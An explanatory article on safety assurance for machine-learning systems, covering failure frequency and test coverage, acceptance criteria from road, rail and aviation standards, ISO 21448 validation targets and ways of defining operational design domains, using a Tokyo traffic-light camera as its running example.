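# How often machine-learning systems meet conditions that make them fail, and how well testing covers those conditions

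## What are failure-causing events, and what do frequency and coverage mean?

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in its intended use. Engineers have long done this for machinery and ordinary software by analysing designs and counting breakdowns. It is harder for machine-learning systems, because their behaviour comes from example data and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Such a system may be a camera that recognises traffic lights, a program that forecasts a shop's sales or a language model that answers questions. Whoever approves it has to judge how often events will occur that make it fail badly (frequency) and how much of the environment in which it will work has been examined (coverage).

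Estimates of frequency and coverage are of little use without each other. A low failure count from driving on dry summer roads is little evidence of how often a system will fail in January, and even a long list of tested conditions does not give a failure rate.

### From snowfall to a collision

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), a voluntary guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), gives the example of a self-driving car in Tokyo that reads traffic lights with a camera and a trained image classifier. The example assumes that snow falls there on one or two days a year.

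AIST describes a situation as a combination of conditions, such as the colour of the lamp, the time of day and the weather. A red light on a clear night and a red light in daytime snow are different situations. Snow may stick to the lamp and hide part of it. If the classifier performs poorly on partly hidden lamps, the snow is a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that activates a weakness in the system and can lead to harm. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses this term. The same snow is not a triggering condition for a classifier trained on many snow-covered lamps, so triggering conditions cannot be identified from weather records alone.

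Suppose the classifier outputs "green" for a red light. This is a failure, meaning an output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement. Here the requirement is that the car recognise every red light in time to stop. If the car then enters the junction and hits a van, the collision is a quality incident, meaning harm or serious loss that results from a failure in use. Most failures do not cause an incident, because the junction is empty or a safety driver brakes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, makes a similar distinction in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, where an "AI incident" involves actual harm and an "AI hazard" only potential harm.

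The word "stated" in the definition of failure matters because the failure rate depends on which requirements a team sets. Matsu (2022), in *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)*, gives a five-grade scale for voice assistants. At the bottom, a user asks for music and gets a fortune-telling program. Near the top, the user asks for a song that suits the summer and gets a song that isn't an obvious summer choice. Matsu treats the three lowest grades as breaches of what any user takes for granted, and adds that the cutoff depends on the product. Two teams using different cutoffs could therefore test the same assistant on the same recordings and correctly report very different failure rates.

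### The chain as a sum

The chain becomes a formula once there is a unit of use. For the camera the natural unit is a demand, one approach to a traffic light. Let *s* stand for a situation, and let the situations be exclusive and together exhaust everything that can happen. Then:

P(incident per demand) = Σₛ P(s) × P(failure | s) × P(harm | failure, s)

The expected number of incidents per demand is a sum over situations. Each situation contributes the product of three probabilities: that it occurs, that the system fails in it, and that the failure leads to harm. Multiplying the sum by the number of demands per hour gives the expected number of incidents per hour. Leaving the probability of harm out of the sum gives the failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of use. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose applying this classical measure to AI systems, together with the mean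 time between failures.

The probabilities P(s) form the operational profile, which describes how likely each situation is in actual use. This depends on when people use the system as well as on how often the conditions occur. If many owners leave the car at home when it snows, the share of junction approaches made in snow is smaller than the share of days with snow.

A trained classifier usually gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so the randomness in P(failure | s) comes from which image arrives. "Daytime snow" includes powder, sleet and a lamp capped with snow, and the probability is an average over all of them. A team that tested only in powder has an estimate for powder, even if it labels the result "daytime snow".

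Each factor requires different evidence. Weather records, traffic counts and logs from cars in service give P(s) for the listed situations. For the others, statisticians estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of situation that nobody has yet observed. P(failure | s) comes from tests, on the road or in simulation. Where failures are too rare to turn up in plain tests, engineers can use importance sampling, which draws test cases from a distribution in which failures are common and reweights the results to recover the true rate. Where tests have shown few or no failures, conservative Bayesian inference combines a few justified prior beliefs with the test results and gives the worst conclusion compatible with both. For P(harm | failure, s), analysts use accident records, near misses and simulations of the surrounding traffic. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the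 largest values in a sample, lets them extrapolate from near misses to collisions.

The last factor depends mostly on what surrounds the classifier. AIST says that strictly guaranteeing a machine-learning component will always operate safely is impractical, and that system builders often rely on surrounding conventional software to catch the component's errors. Human monitoring also affects this factor. A car that is acceptable with a safety driver may no longer be acceptable once the driver is removed, even if the classifier is unchanged.

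### Where coverage enters

Nobody can list every situation, so in practice the sum has two parts. For listed situations the analyst can estimate all three factors. For unlisted ones the only safe assumption is that failure and harm are certain, which gives an upper bound:

P(incident per demand) ≤ Σ over listed s [P(s) × P(failure | s) × P(harm | failure, s)] + P(unlisted situations)

Testers commonly use "coverage" to mean the share of identified situations, or of combinations of them, that have enough data or tests. Coverage concerns only the first part of the bound, so a team can reach 100% coverage of its list and still know nothing about the size of the second part. A gap in coverage also differs from a bad test result. If a team has run no tests in snow, P(failure | snow) is unknown, and an analyst who leaves snow out of the sum is treating that probability as zero.

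Restricting the conditions in which a system is used shortens the list. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A company can exclude snow from the ODD and keep its cars in the garage on snowy days, which removes those terms from the sum. It then needs a way to detect snow that starts during a trip. AIST says analysts must separate two kinds of rare situation. Snowfall in summer is too improbable to design for, but the system has to cope with snowfall in spring in the Tokyo area, even though it may be equally absent from the collected data. Analysts cannot tell the two apart from the data alone, so someone who knows Tokyo's weather has to decide.

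*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) states that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in safety-critical systems. This is an objection to judging safety by any such sum, because the sum is an average and can hide a situation in which the car fails nearly every time, if that situation is rare enough. Frequencies are still needed, because almost any system has some conceivable condition that makes it fail, and without P(s) we can't distinguish a condition that will occur next winter from one that never will. It therefore makes sense to ask for the failure probability in each situation as well as the total.

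### Why machine learning makes both judgements harder

In ordinary development, someone writes down each feature of the world on which the program's behaviour depends, because it has to become a branch or a formula in the code. Under machine learning, AIST explains, details below a certain level are never written down and are present only implicitly, in the training data. This is the attraction of the method. *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* (小西, 大岩 and 妹尾 [Konishi, Oiwa and Seo], 2022), an overview of AIST's work on machine-learning quality, points out that machine learning helps with modern software for which a proper specification is hard to set. But the analysis of conditions that programmers used to do while coding is then missing, unless someone does it separately.

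SQuaRE, the international standard series on software quality, defines most of its quality characteristics for use "under stated conditions". In *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング*, Komiyama and Mukaiyama (2022) write that the training data can be regarded as a learned model's specification, but that the conditions of use are then not always explicit. When they compared SQuaRE's characteristics with AIST's, they found no counterpart for a dataset's coverage or statistical balance. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) had started from the same difficulty in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that many existing methods work poorly on behaviour that comes from training instead of logical design.

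Judgements of frequency are less reliable because the events that matter are inputs nobody listed. A programmer who forgot the case of a snow-covered lamp can sometimes find the omission by reading the code, but a trained network has no line where the case is missing. AIST warns that it may be impossible to identify the cause even after a wrong output. A team that logs a misread light in the snow may therefore not know whether the snow, the low sun or an unusual lamp housing was responsible, or which term of the sum to count the failure in.

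Practitioners commonly have trouble setting quality criteria for learned models, according to *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), a review that pools the experience of at least 4,758 practitioners. They accept that no model is always correct, but find it difficult to say how many mistakes, and of what kind, are acceptable.

### How two Japanese guidelines pose the questions

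Japan has two guidelines that approach the problem differently. One comes from QA4AI, a consortium of practitioners and researchers founded in April 2018. Hitachi (2023), in a presentation on the consortium, assumes that risk never reaches zero, so the task is to keep the risk of the whole system well below the most that society will accept. The QA4AI guideline has a checklist for each of five axes: Data Integrity, Model Robustness, System Quality, Process Agility and Customer Expectation.

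System Quality concerns the product as a whole. Of the nine items that 込山 and 向山 list under it, two deal with incidents, namely avoiding accidents and limiting their effects. Avoiding accidents depends on all three factors in the sum, while limiting their effects concerns severity, which a probability of harm leaves out. Breadth of conditions is listed under Model Robustness, as the diversity of the validation data. An assessor of the Tokyo camera would have to use both axes, because confirming that the system avoids accidents requires knowing that misread lights are rare, and the evidence for that is only as good as the range of lights, weather and streets it covers.

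AIST starts from the data. It assumes that external qualities such as safety cannot in general be measured satisfactorily as a number, so it infers them from nine internal qualities of the data, the model and the surrounding software. This position is more modest than the sum above implies. The drawback is that a developer can meet every internal requirement and still have no rate to compare with a limit. AIST's main contribution here is the contrast between two of the nine qualities.

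AIST defines coverage as having enough data, especially test data, for every combination of situations the system must support. For traffic lights, this means including every form of lamp used in each prefecture, at its various heights and distances. Uniformity means that each situation appears in the dataset as often as it occurs in real use, so despite the name, a uniform dataset has very unequal amounts of each situation.

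Coverage and uniformity conflict when a condition is rare. If it snows on one or two days a year, a dataset that keeps the true proportions contains roughly one snow image in every 180 to 365, so collecting 1,000 snow images would take about 180,000 to 365,000 images. AIST therefore accepts that developers may give snow a larger share than it has in reality, because a misread traffic light on a snowy day can kill someone. In AIST's second example, a program that predicts sales for a Tokyo shop, uniformity should come first. Training the program heavily on the one or two snowy days may worsen its predictions for all other weather and so lower the average profit, while a bad forecast on a snowy day only leaves the shop with some unsold lunches.

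AIST adds that training and testing may call for different balances. Frequency estimates depend on the balance of the test set. A test set with extra snow gives a precise estimate of P(failure | snow), but its overall error rate estimates the rate in Tokyo only after each situation is reweighted by its real share. A test set in true proportion gives the overall rate directly, but has only a few images from which to estimate the failure rate in snow. Without reweighting, extra snow makes a classifier that does poorly in snow look worse than it will be in use, while extra easy images make it look better.

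These passages are from the guideline's third English edition, which covers supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). AIST published a fourth edition in Japanese, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), in December of that year, and AIST's course notice *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026) mentions no later edition. AIST has written separate documents for newer kinds of system. *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025) covers generative AI, and *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) covers models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images.

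### Chance events and attacks

Everything so far has assumed that situations arise independently of the model's weaknesses. Snow, for example, does not fall more often on lamps that the classifier misreads. Last decade's snowfall is therefore a fair guide to P(snow), and a random sample of junctions fairly represents the problems the classifier will meet.

An attacker breaks that connection. AIST treats AI security as a quality of its own for this reason: a system may meet all its other goals in natural use, and a malicious person can still alter the environment or the input so that it fails. The altered input may even lie within the specification, as an ordinary camera image would. Someone who wants the Tokyo car to run a red light will look for the film or sticker that makes the classifier fail and put it on the lamp. For an attacker who knows the system well, the average over situations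 gives way to a maximum:

P(incident | attack) = max over the situations s within the attacker's reach of P(failure | s) × P(harm | failure, s)

P(s) no longer appears in the expression. A pattern of stickers that would never arise by chance adds nothing to the natural failure rate, but it may determine the whole result under attack. Tampering with training data has a similar effect. If someone has trained the system to respond to a particular odd mark, a test set that matches ordinary use will show no failures from it, which is correct for ordinary use.

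Multiplying the maximum by the rate of attempted attacks may give a tolerable estimate of frequency for a known and steady nuisance such as petty fraud. In general, though, the rate of attempts depends on whether attacks succeed, and it can jump within days once someone publishes a method. It is more useful to measure how much effort skilled testers need to find an input that causes a failure, and how many tries the system allows. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches certainty for any *p* above zero as *k* grows without limit.

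Failure-causing events cannot always be clearly classed as chance or attack. Pedestrians who learn that self-driving cars always yield may start to step out in front of them, and a user whose request a language model has refused may reword it several times with no bad intent. These people are not attackers, but the situations the system meets have begun to depend on how it behaves, so an operational profile recorded before its release no longer describes its use.

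## How rare is rare enough?

An estimated incident rate supports a decision only if someone has set a rate to compare it with. That rate, called the acceptance criterion, is the highest rate of harm or failure that a developer, regulator or society will tolerate. It has to be chosen rather than measured, because it is a judgement about how much risk people may impose on one another.

### Principles for choosing a limit

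The rules for automated driving rely mainly on comparison with whatever the system replaces. Under the principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. A stricter version, positive risk balance, requires a net reduction in harm. The case for comparison is that if automated cars would kill fewer people than the drivers they replace, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. The main objection is that the result depends on which drivers the system is compared with. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system can beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Comparison is also impossible for a task that no human did before.

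A fixed societal limit avoids that problem. Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), engineers start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which the European railway standard gives as about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year for children aged 5 to 15. A new technical system may add at most 10⁻⁵ to that rate. Everyone gets the same protection, whatever the system replaces. But the limit does not account for the system's benefits, and it applies to each system separately, so twenty systems that each added the maximum would double the children's death rate.

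British safety law instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer must keep making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. The advantage is that work doesn't stop once a system meets a set limit. If a cheap lens heater would halve the misreadings in snow, the developer should fit it even if the car already beats human drivers. But the developer, who pays for the heater, has much of the say in what counts as "reasonably" practicable, and testers have no number to test against. British regulators therefore pair ALARP with a ceiling of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year for members of the public.

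A system can satisfy all of these principles in total or on average. Another principle is that no group may face more risk than before. People who get little benefit from a system have a fair complaint if it makes their street more dangerous. But applied strictly, this principle could block a system that would save thousands of lives if it slightly raised the risk for a few hundred people. Anyone who divides the population finely enough will find such a group.

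### Numerical limits in use

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a band of tolerable rates for dangerous failures of a safety function:

| Level | Function in frequent or continuous use (per hour) | Function needed at most once a year (per demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
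| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Engineers calculate these figures for random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. For software, the standard requires stricter development methods at each higher level, because a software fault produces the same error whenever the same conditions return. A trained classifier's misreadings also recur under the same conditions. A SIL 3 label on a camera's software is therefore no evidence that the camera misreads fewer than one light in ten million hours.

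Civil aviation sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that each failure condition in the worst class, catastrophic, must have a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators derived this limit from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of that rate to aircraft systems and assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

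The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing a system to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This figure is not a legal maximum, because the manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the risk is still not unreasonable. It is also looser than the railway limit. If everyone killed were the only passenger in the car, someone who rode for an hour a day would face a risk of death of 3.65 × 10⁻⁵ per year, over three times what MEM allows.

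The same regulation also has requirements that specify no rate. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote but added rules for automated valet parking, including one that the vehicle avoid colliding with anything in its path. According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the acceptance criterion applies to the residual risk, which comes from situations that no explicit requirement covers and from unusual conditions in which the system fails to meet a requirement. The JRC adds that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles.

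The United Nations took a less numerical approach. In June 2026 its forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by the law firm Bennett Jones, lists the main requirements of the two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the system may not modify itself by learning in real time. This ban matters for any estimate of failure rates because test results describe the version that the manufacturer tested.

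"Competent and careful" is a stricter comparison than "average", but it sets no numerical limit. The January draft centred on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and set no single performance metric, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A proposed change to the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the comparison, with no approach presumed better than another. Two companies could satisfy the same rule with different limits, and an authority would have to examine the assumptions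 behind each limit before comparing them.

### ISO 21448 step by step

ISO 21448 is the standard car makers use to decide how much testing a hazard requires. It covers harm that occurs when nothing in the vehicle has broken, for instance because a sensor cannot detect objects well enough or the specification missed a case. ISO 26262 covers electronic faults, and other standards cover attacks. German law treats compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment, as Putze and colleagues point out, so its details have legal weight.

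An annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that went out for comment, applies the method to automatic emergency braking. The example is titled "definition and validation of an acceptable false positive activation rate". A false positive here means that the car brakes hard when it doesn't need to.

The developer first identifies the hazard, here that a following car may hit the braking car from behind. The developer then asks whether the hazard could cause no harm, or whether the people involved could generally control the situation. If neither is true, the hazard needs an acceptance criterion, which the standard allows the developer to base on GAMAB, positive risk balance, ALARP or MEM. The criterion need not be a rate. For example, the draft suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known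 to handle.

Next the developer looks for triggering conditions, such as a steel bridge that gives a strong radar echo, and evaluates how the system responds to them. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and there must be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

The developer then derives a validation target, the amount of testing that would show, at a stated confidence, that the system meets the criterion. Putze and colleagues reproduce the annex's formula:

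A = R × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

*A* is the acceptable rate of harm, and *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB), here false braking. The other factors are the probabilities that false braking happens in a dangerous scenario (E), that nobody then controls the situation (C), and that the result is severe enough to count (S). Solving for *R* gives the tolerable rate of false braking.

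Suppose *A* is 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour. Suppose also that a car is following closely in 1 of 10 false activations, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 1 of 10 of those cases, and 1 in 100 of the collisions causes a serious injury. The tolerable rate *R* is then 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴, or one false activation per 10,000 hours. If false activations follow a Poisson distribution (independent events at a constant rate), showing at confidence α that the rate is no higher than *R* takes −ln(1 − α) ÷ *R* hours without a false activation. At 95% confidence, that is about 30,000 hours. Testing the injury rate directly would take about 300 million hours without a serious injury.

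The three conditional probabilities account for the whole reduction in required test hours, so an error in any of them makes the target wrong. If following drivers fail to react in time in half the cases rather than a tenth, the target rises from 30,000 hours to 150,000, and a team that stopped at 30,000 would wrongly believe it had tested enough.

Finally, the developer evaluates the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately, then decides whether to release the cars. Monitoring continues once they are in use.

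### Where the standard is unclear

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found that some of the standard's central terms are defined using undefined ones. The standard defines a hazard by reference to "hazardous behaviour", which neither it nor ISO 26262 defines. Defining hazardous behaviour by its causes or effects would be circular, because the definitions of those already refer to it. The standard's goal, the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards, therefore lacks a clear definition.

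By definition, an acceptance criterion concerns harm to people, but Putze and colleagues found that the standard also uses the term for hazards, hazardous events and the vehicle's behaviour. In the braking example, the limit on injuries and the limit on false activations differ by a factor of 10,000, so a supplier and a car maker who agree to "a criterion of 10⁻⁸ per hour" need to state what they are counting.

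The proposed fix defines a chain of terms, starting from harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard, and a hazardous event is a hazard combined with a scenario in which it can cause harm.

The formula has three faults, according to Putze and colleagues. First, its later probabilities do not take earlier conditions into account. The chance that a rear-end collision injures someone depends on where and how the car braked, so the last factor should be conditional on everything earlier in the chain. Second, the formula links each harm to one hazardous behaviour, when several can lead to the same harm. Third, the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. For example, a car whose route planner tends to choose motorways will more often have fast traffic close behind it.

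They illustrate the missing sum with sheets of ice on the roof of a truck. An automated car may fail to recognise the load and follow too closely. It may also recognise the falling ice and swerve towards a vehicle in the next lane. Either can end with the ice hitting the car, so a limit on that harm has to cover both. They propose to add up every known combination of triggering condition *T*, hazardous behaviour *B* and hazardous event *E* that leads to a harm *H*:

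P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The result is an upper bound because the sum counts the same harm twice when combinations overlap. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) also gives a shorter version without *E*, which has the same form as the sum for the Tokyo traffic-light camera, with a condition, a failure and a harm.

The correction is sound, but it makes the work harder because it replaces one testing target with many. Each probability needs either evidence from the particular system or a reason why that evidence is unnecessary. As with the Tokyo camera, the bound also has to allow for conditions that nobody listed.

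### From a system limit to a camera

The same arithmetic can turn a limit for the whole car into a limit for a single component. The table below does this for the Tokyo camera, starting from the EU's indicative figure. The values are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | What remains tolerable |
|---|---|
| The whole car meets the EU's indicative figure | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| Half the budget is for weaknesses in perception and planning, and the rest for hardware faults and attacks | 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour |
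| A tenth of that half is for running red lights | 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour |
| The car approaches 10 red lights per hour | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per red-light approach |
| One in 5,000 red lights run leads to a death | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ red lights run per approach |
| Other safeguards stop the car after 9 of 10 misreadings | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ misreadings per approach |

The camera is therefore allowed to misread one red light in 40,000. Developers make such allocations because this target is far easier to meet than one death in ten million hours.

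The team chooses how to divide the budget among hazards, and it can defend the share it gives to one only by showing that the others fit into what is left. The team can get the number of red lights per hour from logs. The one-in-5,000 figure is harder to get because accident records describe human drivers, many of whom run a light just after it changes, while a car that has misread the light may enter at full speed in the middle of the red phase.

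The factor of ten for the safeguards is probably the least reliable part of this estimate. It holds only if the safeguards still work when the camera fails, and snow that hides the lamp may also block a second camera's view. If the safeguards catch only half of the misreadings, the camera's limit tightens to one in 200,000.

The limit is per approach, but test sets are usually counted in images, and the camera may take hundreds of images on one approach. A simple vote among those images would remove nearly all the errors if they were independent, but a lamp capped with snow looks much the same in every image, so the errors tend to occur on the same approach.

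### The arithmetic of scale

A failure rate that sounds negligible can still produce many failures when many systems are in use. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, one car driven continuously would run for over 1,100 years on average before a fatal crash. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 10 hours a day, covers a million hours daily and would have a death about every ten days.

General-purpose language models handle much larger volumes. Suppose a model breaks a serious safety requirement once in ten million messages, a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per message. At a billion messages a day, this gives 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. To expect only one failure a year, the developer would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per message.

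At the same rate, someone who sends 10 messages a day has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of meeting such a failure in a year. This individual risk is a reasonable basis for the limit if a failure mostly hurts the person who sent the message, but the yearly total of failures matters more if one failure could help someone hurt many other people.

The best-known thresholds for these models, in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly concern capability, such as whether a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not specify how often those safeguards may fail, so it cannot replace an acceptable failure rate per message or per year. Comparing these models with humans is also difficult, because no single human activity corresponds to a billion messages on every subject.

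### When the average hides who bears the risk

A system can meet its limit on average while far exceeding it in one place. Suppose an automated taxi service causes 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on 95% of its driving and 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the one district where it does the other 5%. The average is 0.925 × 10⁻⁷, just below the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷, but the district's rate is nine times that figure and nearly half of the deaths occur there.

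The same can happen with a condition. Suppose the Tokyo camera meets snow on one approach in 1,000 and misreads one red light in 50 in snow. Snow then contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ misreadings per approach, which fits within the allocated 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ if the camera does well in other weather. With the other assumptions unchanged, the car in snow would cause 4 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour through red lights alone, 40 times the limit for the whole vehicle. For the language model, all 100 daily failures might fall on speakers of one language, who send 1% of the messages. Their failure rate would be 10⁻⁵ per message, 100 times the average.

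Total risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. If automated cars cut occupant deaths in a city from 80 to 40 a year but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, total deaths would fall by 30% while pedestrian deaths rose by 50%. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk refers to the overall level for occupants and other road users, so on a literal reading this city would pass. ISO 21448's condition about specific road users is a better safeguard, but it covers only known scenarios and does not define how much risk to one group is unreasonable.

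The JRC's guidance partly addresses this by having manufacturers quantify the residual risk of each scenario before combining these risks into a total. The authority can then find the scenarios with the highest risk and ask for extra measures there. The guidance also warns that simply adding up the residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

A strict rule that no group may be worse off is probably unworkable, but a maximum failure rate for each of a few groups and conditions, chosen before testing, is workable. It requires more evidence, though. If a group accounts for 1% of use, a test programme that follows real use must be 100 times as large to show the same failure rate for that group as for everyone together, unless the developer deliberately tests more in the situations that group meets.

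## How is coverage of the operating environment examined?

A separate limit for each condition presupposes a list of conditions, and any coverage figure depends on how engineers drew that list up.

### Attributes and values

Engineers usually break the environment into attributes, such as weather, and give each attribute a set of values, such as snow. One value from each attribute makes a situation. AIST illustrates this with the program that forecasts sales for a Tokyo shop:

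| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Monday, midweek, Friday, Saturday, holiday | 5 |
| Weather | sunny, cloudy, light rain, heavy rain, snow | 5 |
| Time | morning, before noon, noon, afternoon, evening, night, midnight | 7 |
| Season | spring, summer, autumn, winter | 4 |
| Event nearby | yes, no | 2 |

Teams look for attributes in two ways. In top-down analysis, they work back from a harm to its causes. For the Tokyo camera, a team would work back from the car running a red light to causes such as low sun or a lamp capped with snow. In bottom-up analysis, the team searches data from its early trials for groups of inputs that differ from one another or on which the model does badly. This can reveal differences that no one would have thought to specify. One of AIST's examples is whether a traffic light hangs horizontally or vertically, which makes no difference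 to a driver but may cause a network to process the two as different objects.

Collecting trial data and asking people to imagine hazards can each partly fill the other's gaps. Trial data from July will not include snow, and people asked to imagine hazards tend to name conditions that are hard for people rather than for machines. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific academies, therefore calls for combining the two. It adds that existing tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, are only a start. Engineers need to see variation in meaning ("a cyclist at dusk") as well as in raw signals.

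AIST also says developers should normally define attributes for differences that change the correct output, differences that the specification names, and conditions likely to affect performance, such as backlight. They can usually leave differences to training if a random sample will contain them anyway, such as the many ways people write the figure 8, or if a program can generate them, such as shifted and rotated images. Any attribute table for a learned system is incomplete by design, because a team that could analyse every situation in minute detail could write an ordinary program and would gain nothing from machine learning.

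### Standard descriptions for roads and aircraft

Car makers can start from the attributes in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which gives a taxonomy for describing the ODD of an automated vehicle. The taxonomy has three top-level groups. Scenery covers things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each group branches into finer attributes, which developers may extend.

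Two of the rules affect coverage directly. A developer who names a broad attribute also includes everything under it, so listing "rainfall" without a limit claims every intensity of rain. If the car can handle only light rain, the ODD has to set a limit, such as less than 2.5 mm per hour. Attributes can also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Driving at 60 km/h is therefore inside the ODD only in dry weather, and a table that lists speed and rain separately would not show this restriction.

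ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD) to analyse coverage, and recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. The standard excludes test procedures, so developers still have to decide how much coverage is enough. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. It accepts that no practical ODD definition will include every attribute or occurrence there, and asks for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

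In aviation, the term "operational design domain" (ODD) has a narrower meaning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has developers define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the machine-learning component. For a camera system that finds runways, "daylight approaches" might be enough for the system's operational domain. The component's ODD would also need to cover details such as the angle of the sun to the lens and the width of the runway in pixels. EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a prerequisite for good training and test data, because the ODD determines which data the developer selects and collects.

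It is less clear how to write an operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a framework for defining ODDs because developers have no further guidance on them. For the data that follow from the ODD, EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, offers a grid for selecting methods to check that a dataset is complete and representative. EASA's rules are also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the agency's first proposed AI rules closed in March 2026 and that it had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

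### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts sometimes cannot write down the boundary of the operating conditions at all, for instance when it depends on how altitude, speed and weather interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to derive it from records of past operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the values of the attributes. The method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded point *i*, with value 1 at the point itself and falling towards 0 with distance. It then combines these functions into one score for any condition *x*:

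α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Each recorded point scores conditions with a bell-shaped curve, which is wide for points with close neighbours, to bridge the gaps between them, and narrow for isolated points. To combine the scores for a condition, the method subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results over all recorded points, and subtracts the product from 1. Two scores of 0.5, for example, combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its combined score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold with records held back from the construction, so that, for example, at most 10% of future records from the same source should fall outside the ODD. If the developer has examples of conditions that are definitely outside, the method shrinks the nearest curves until those examples score below a chosen maximum.

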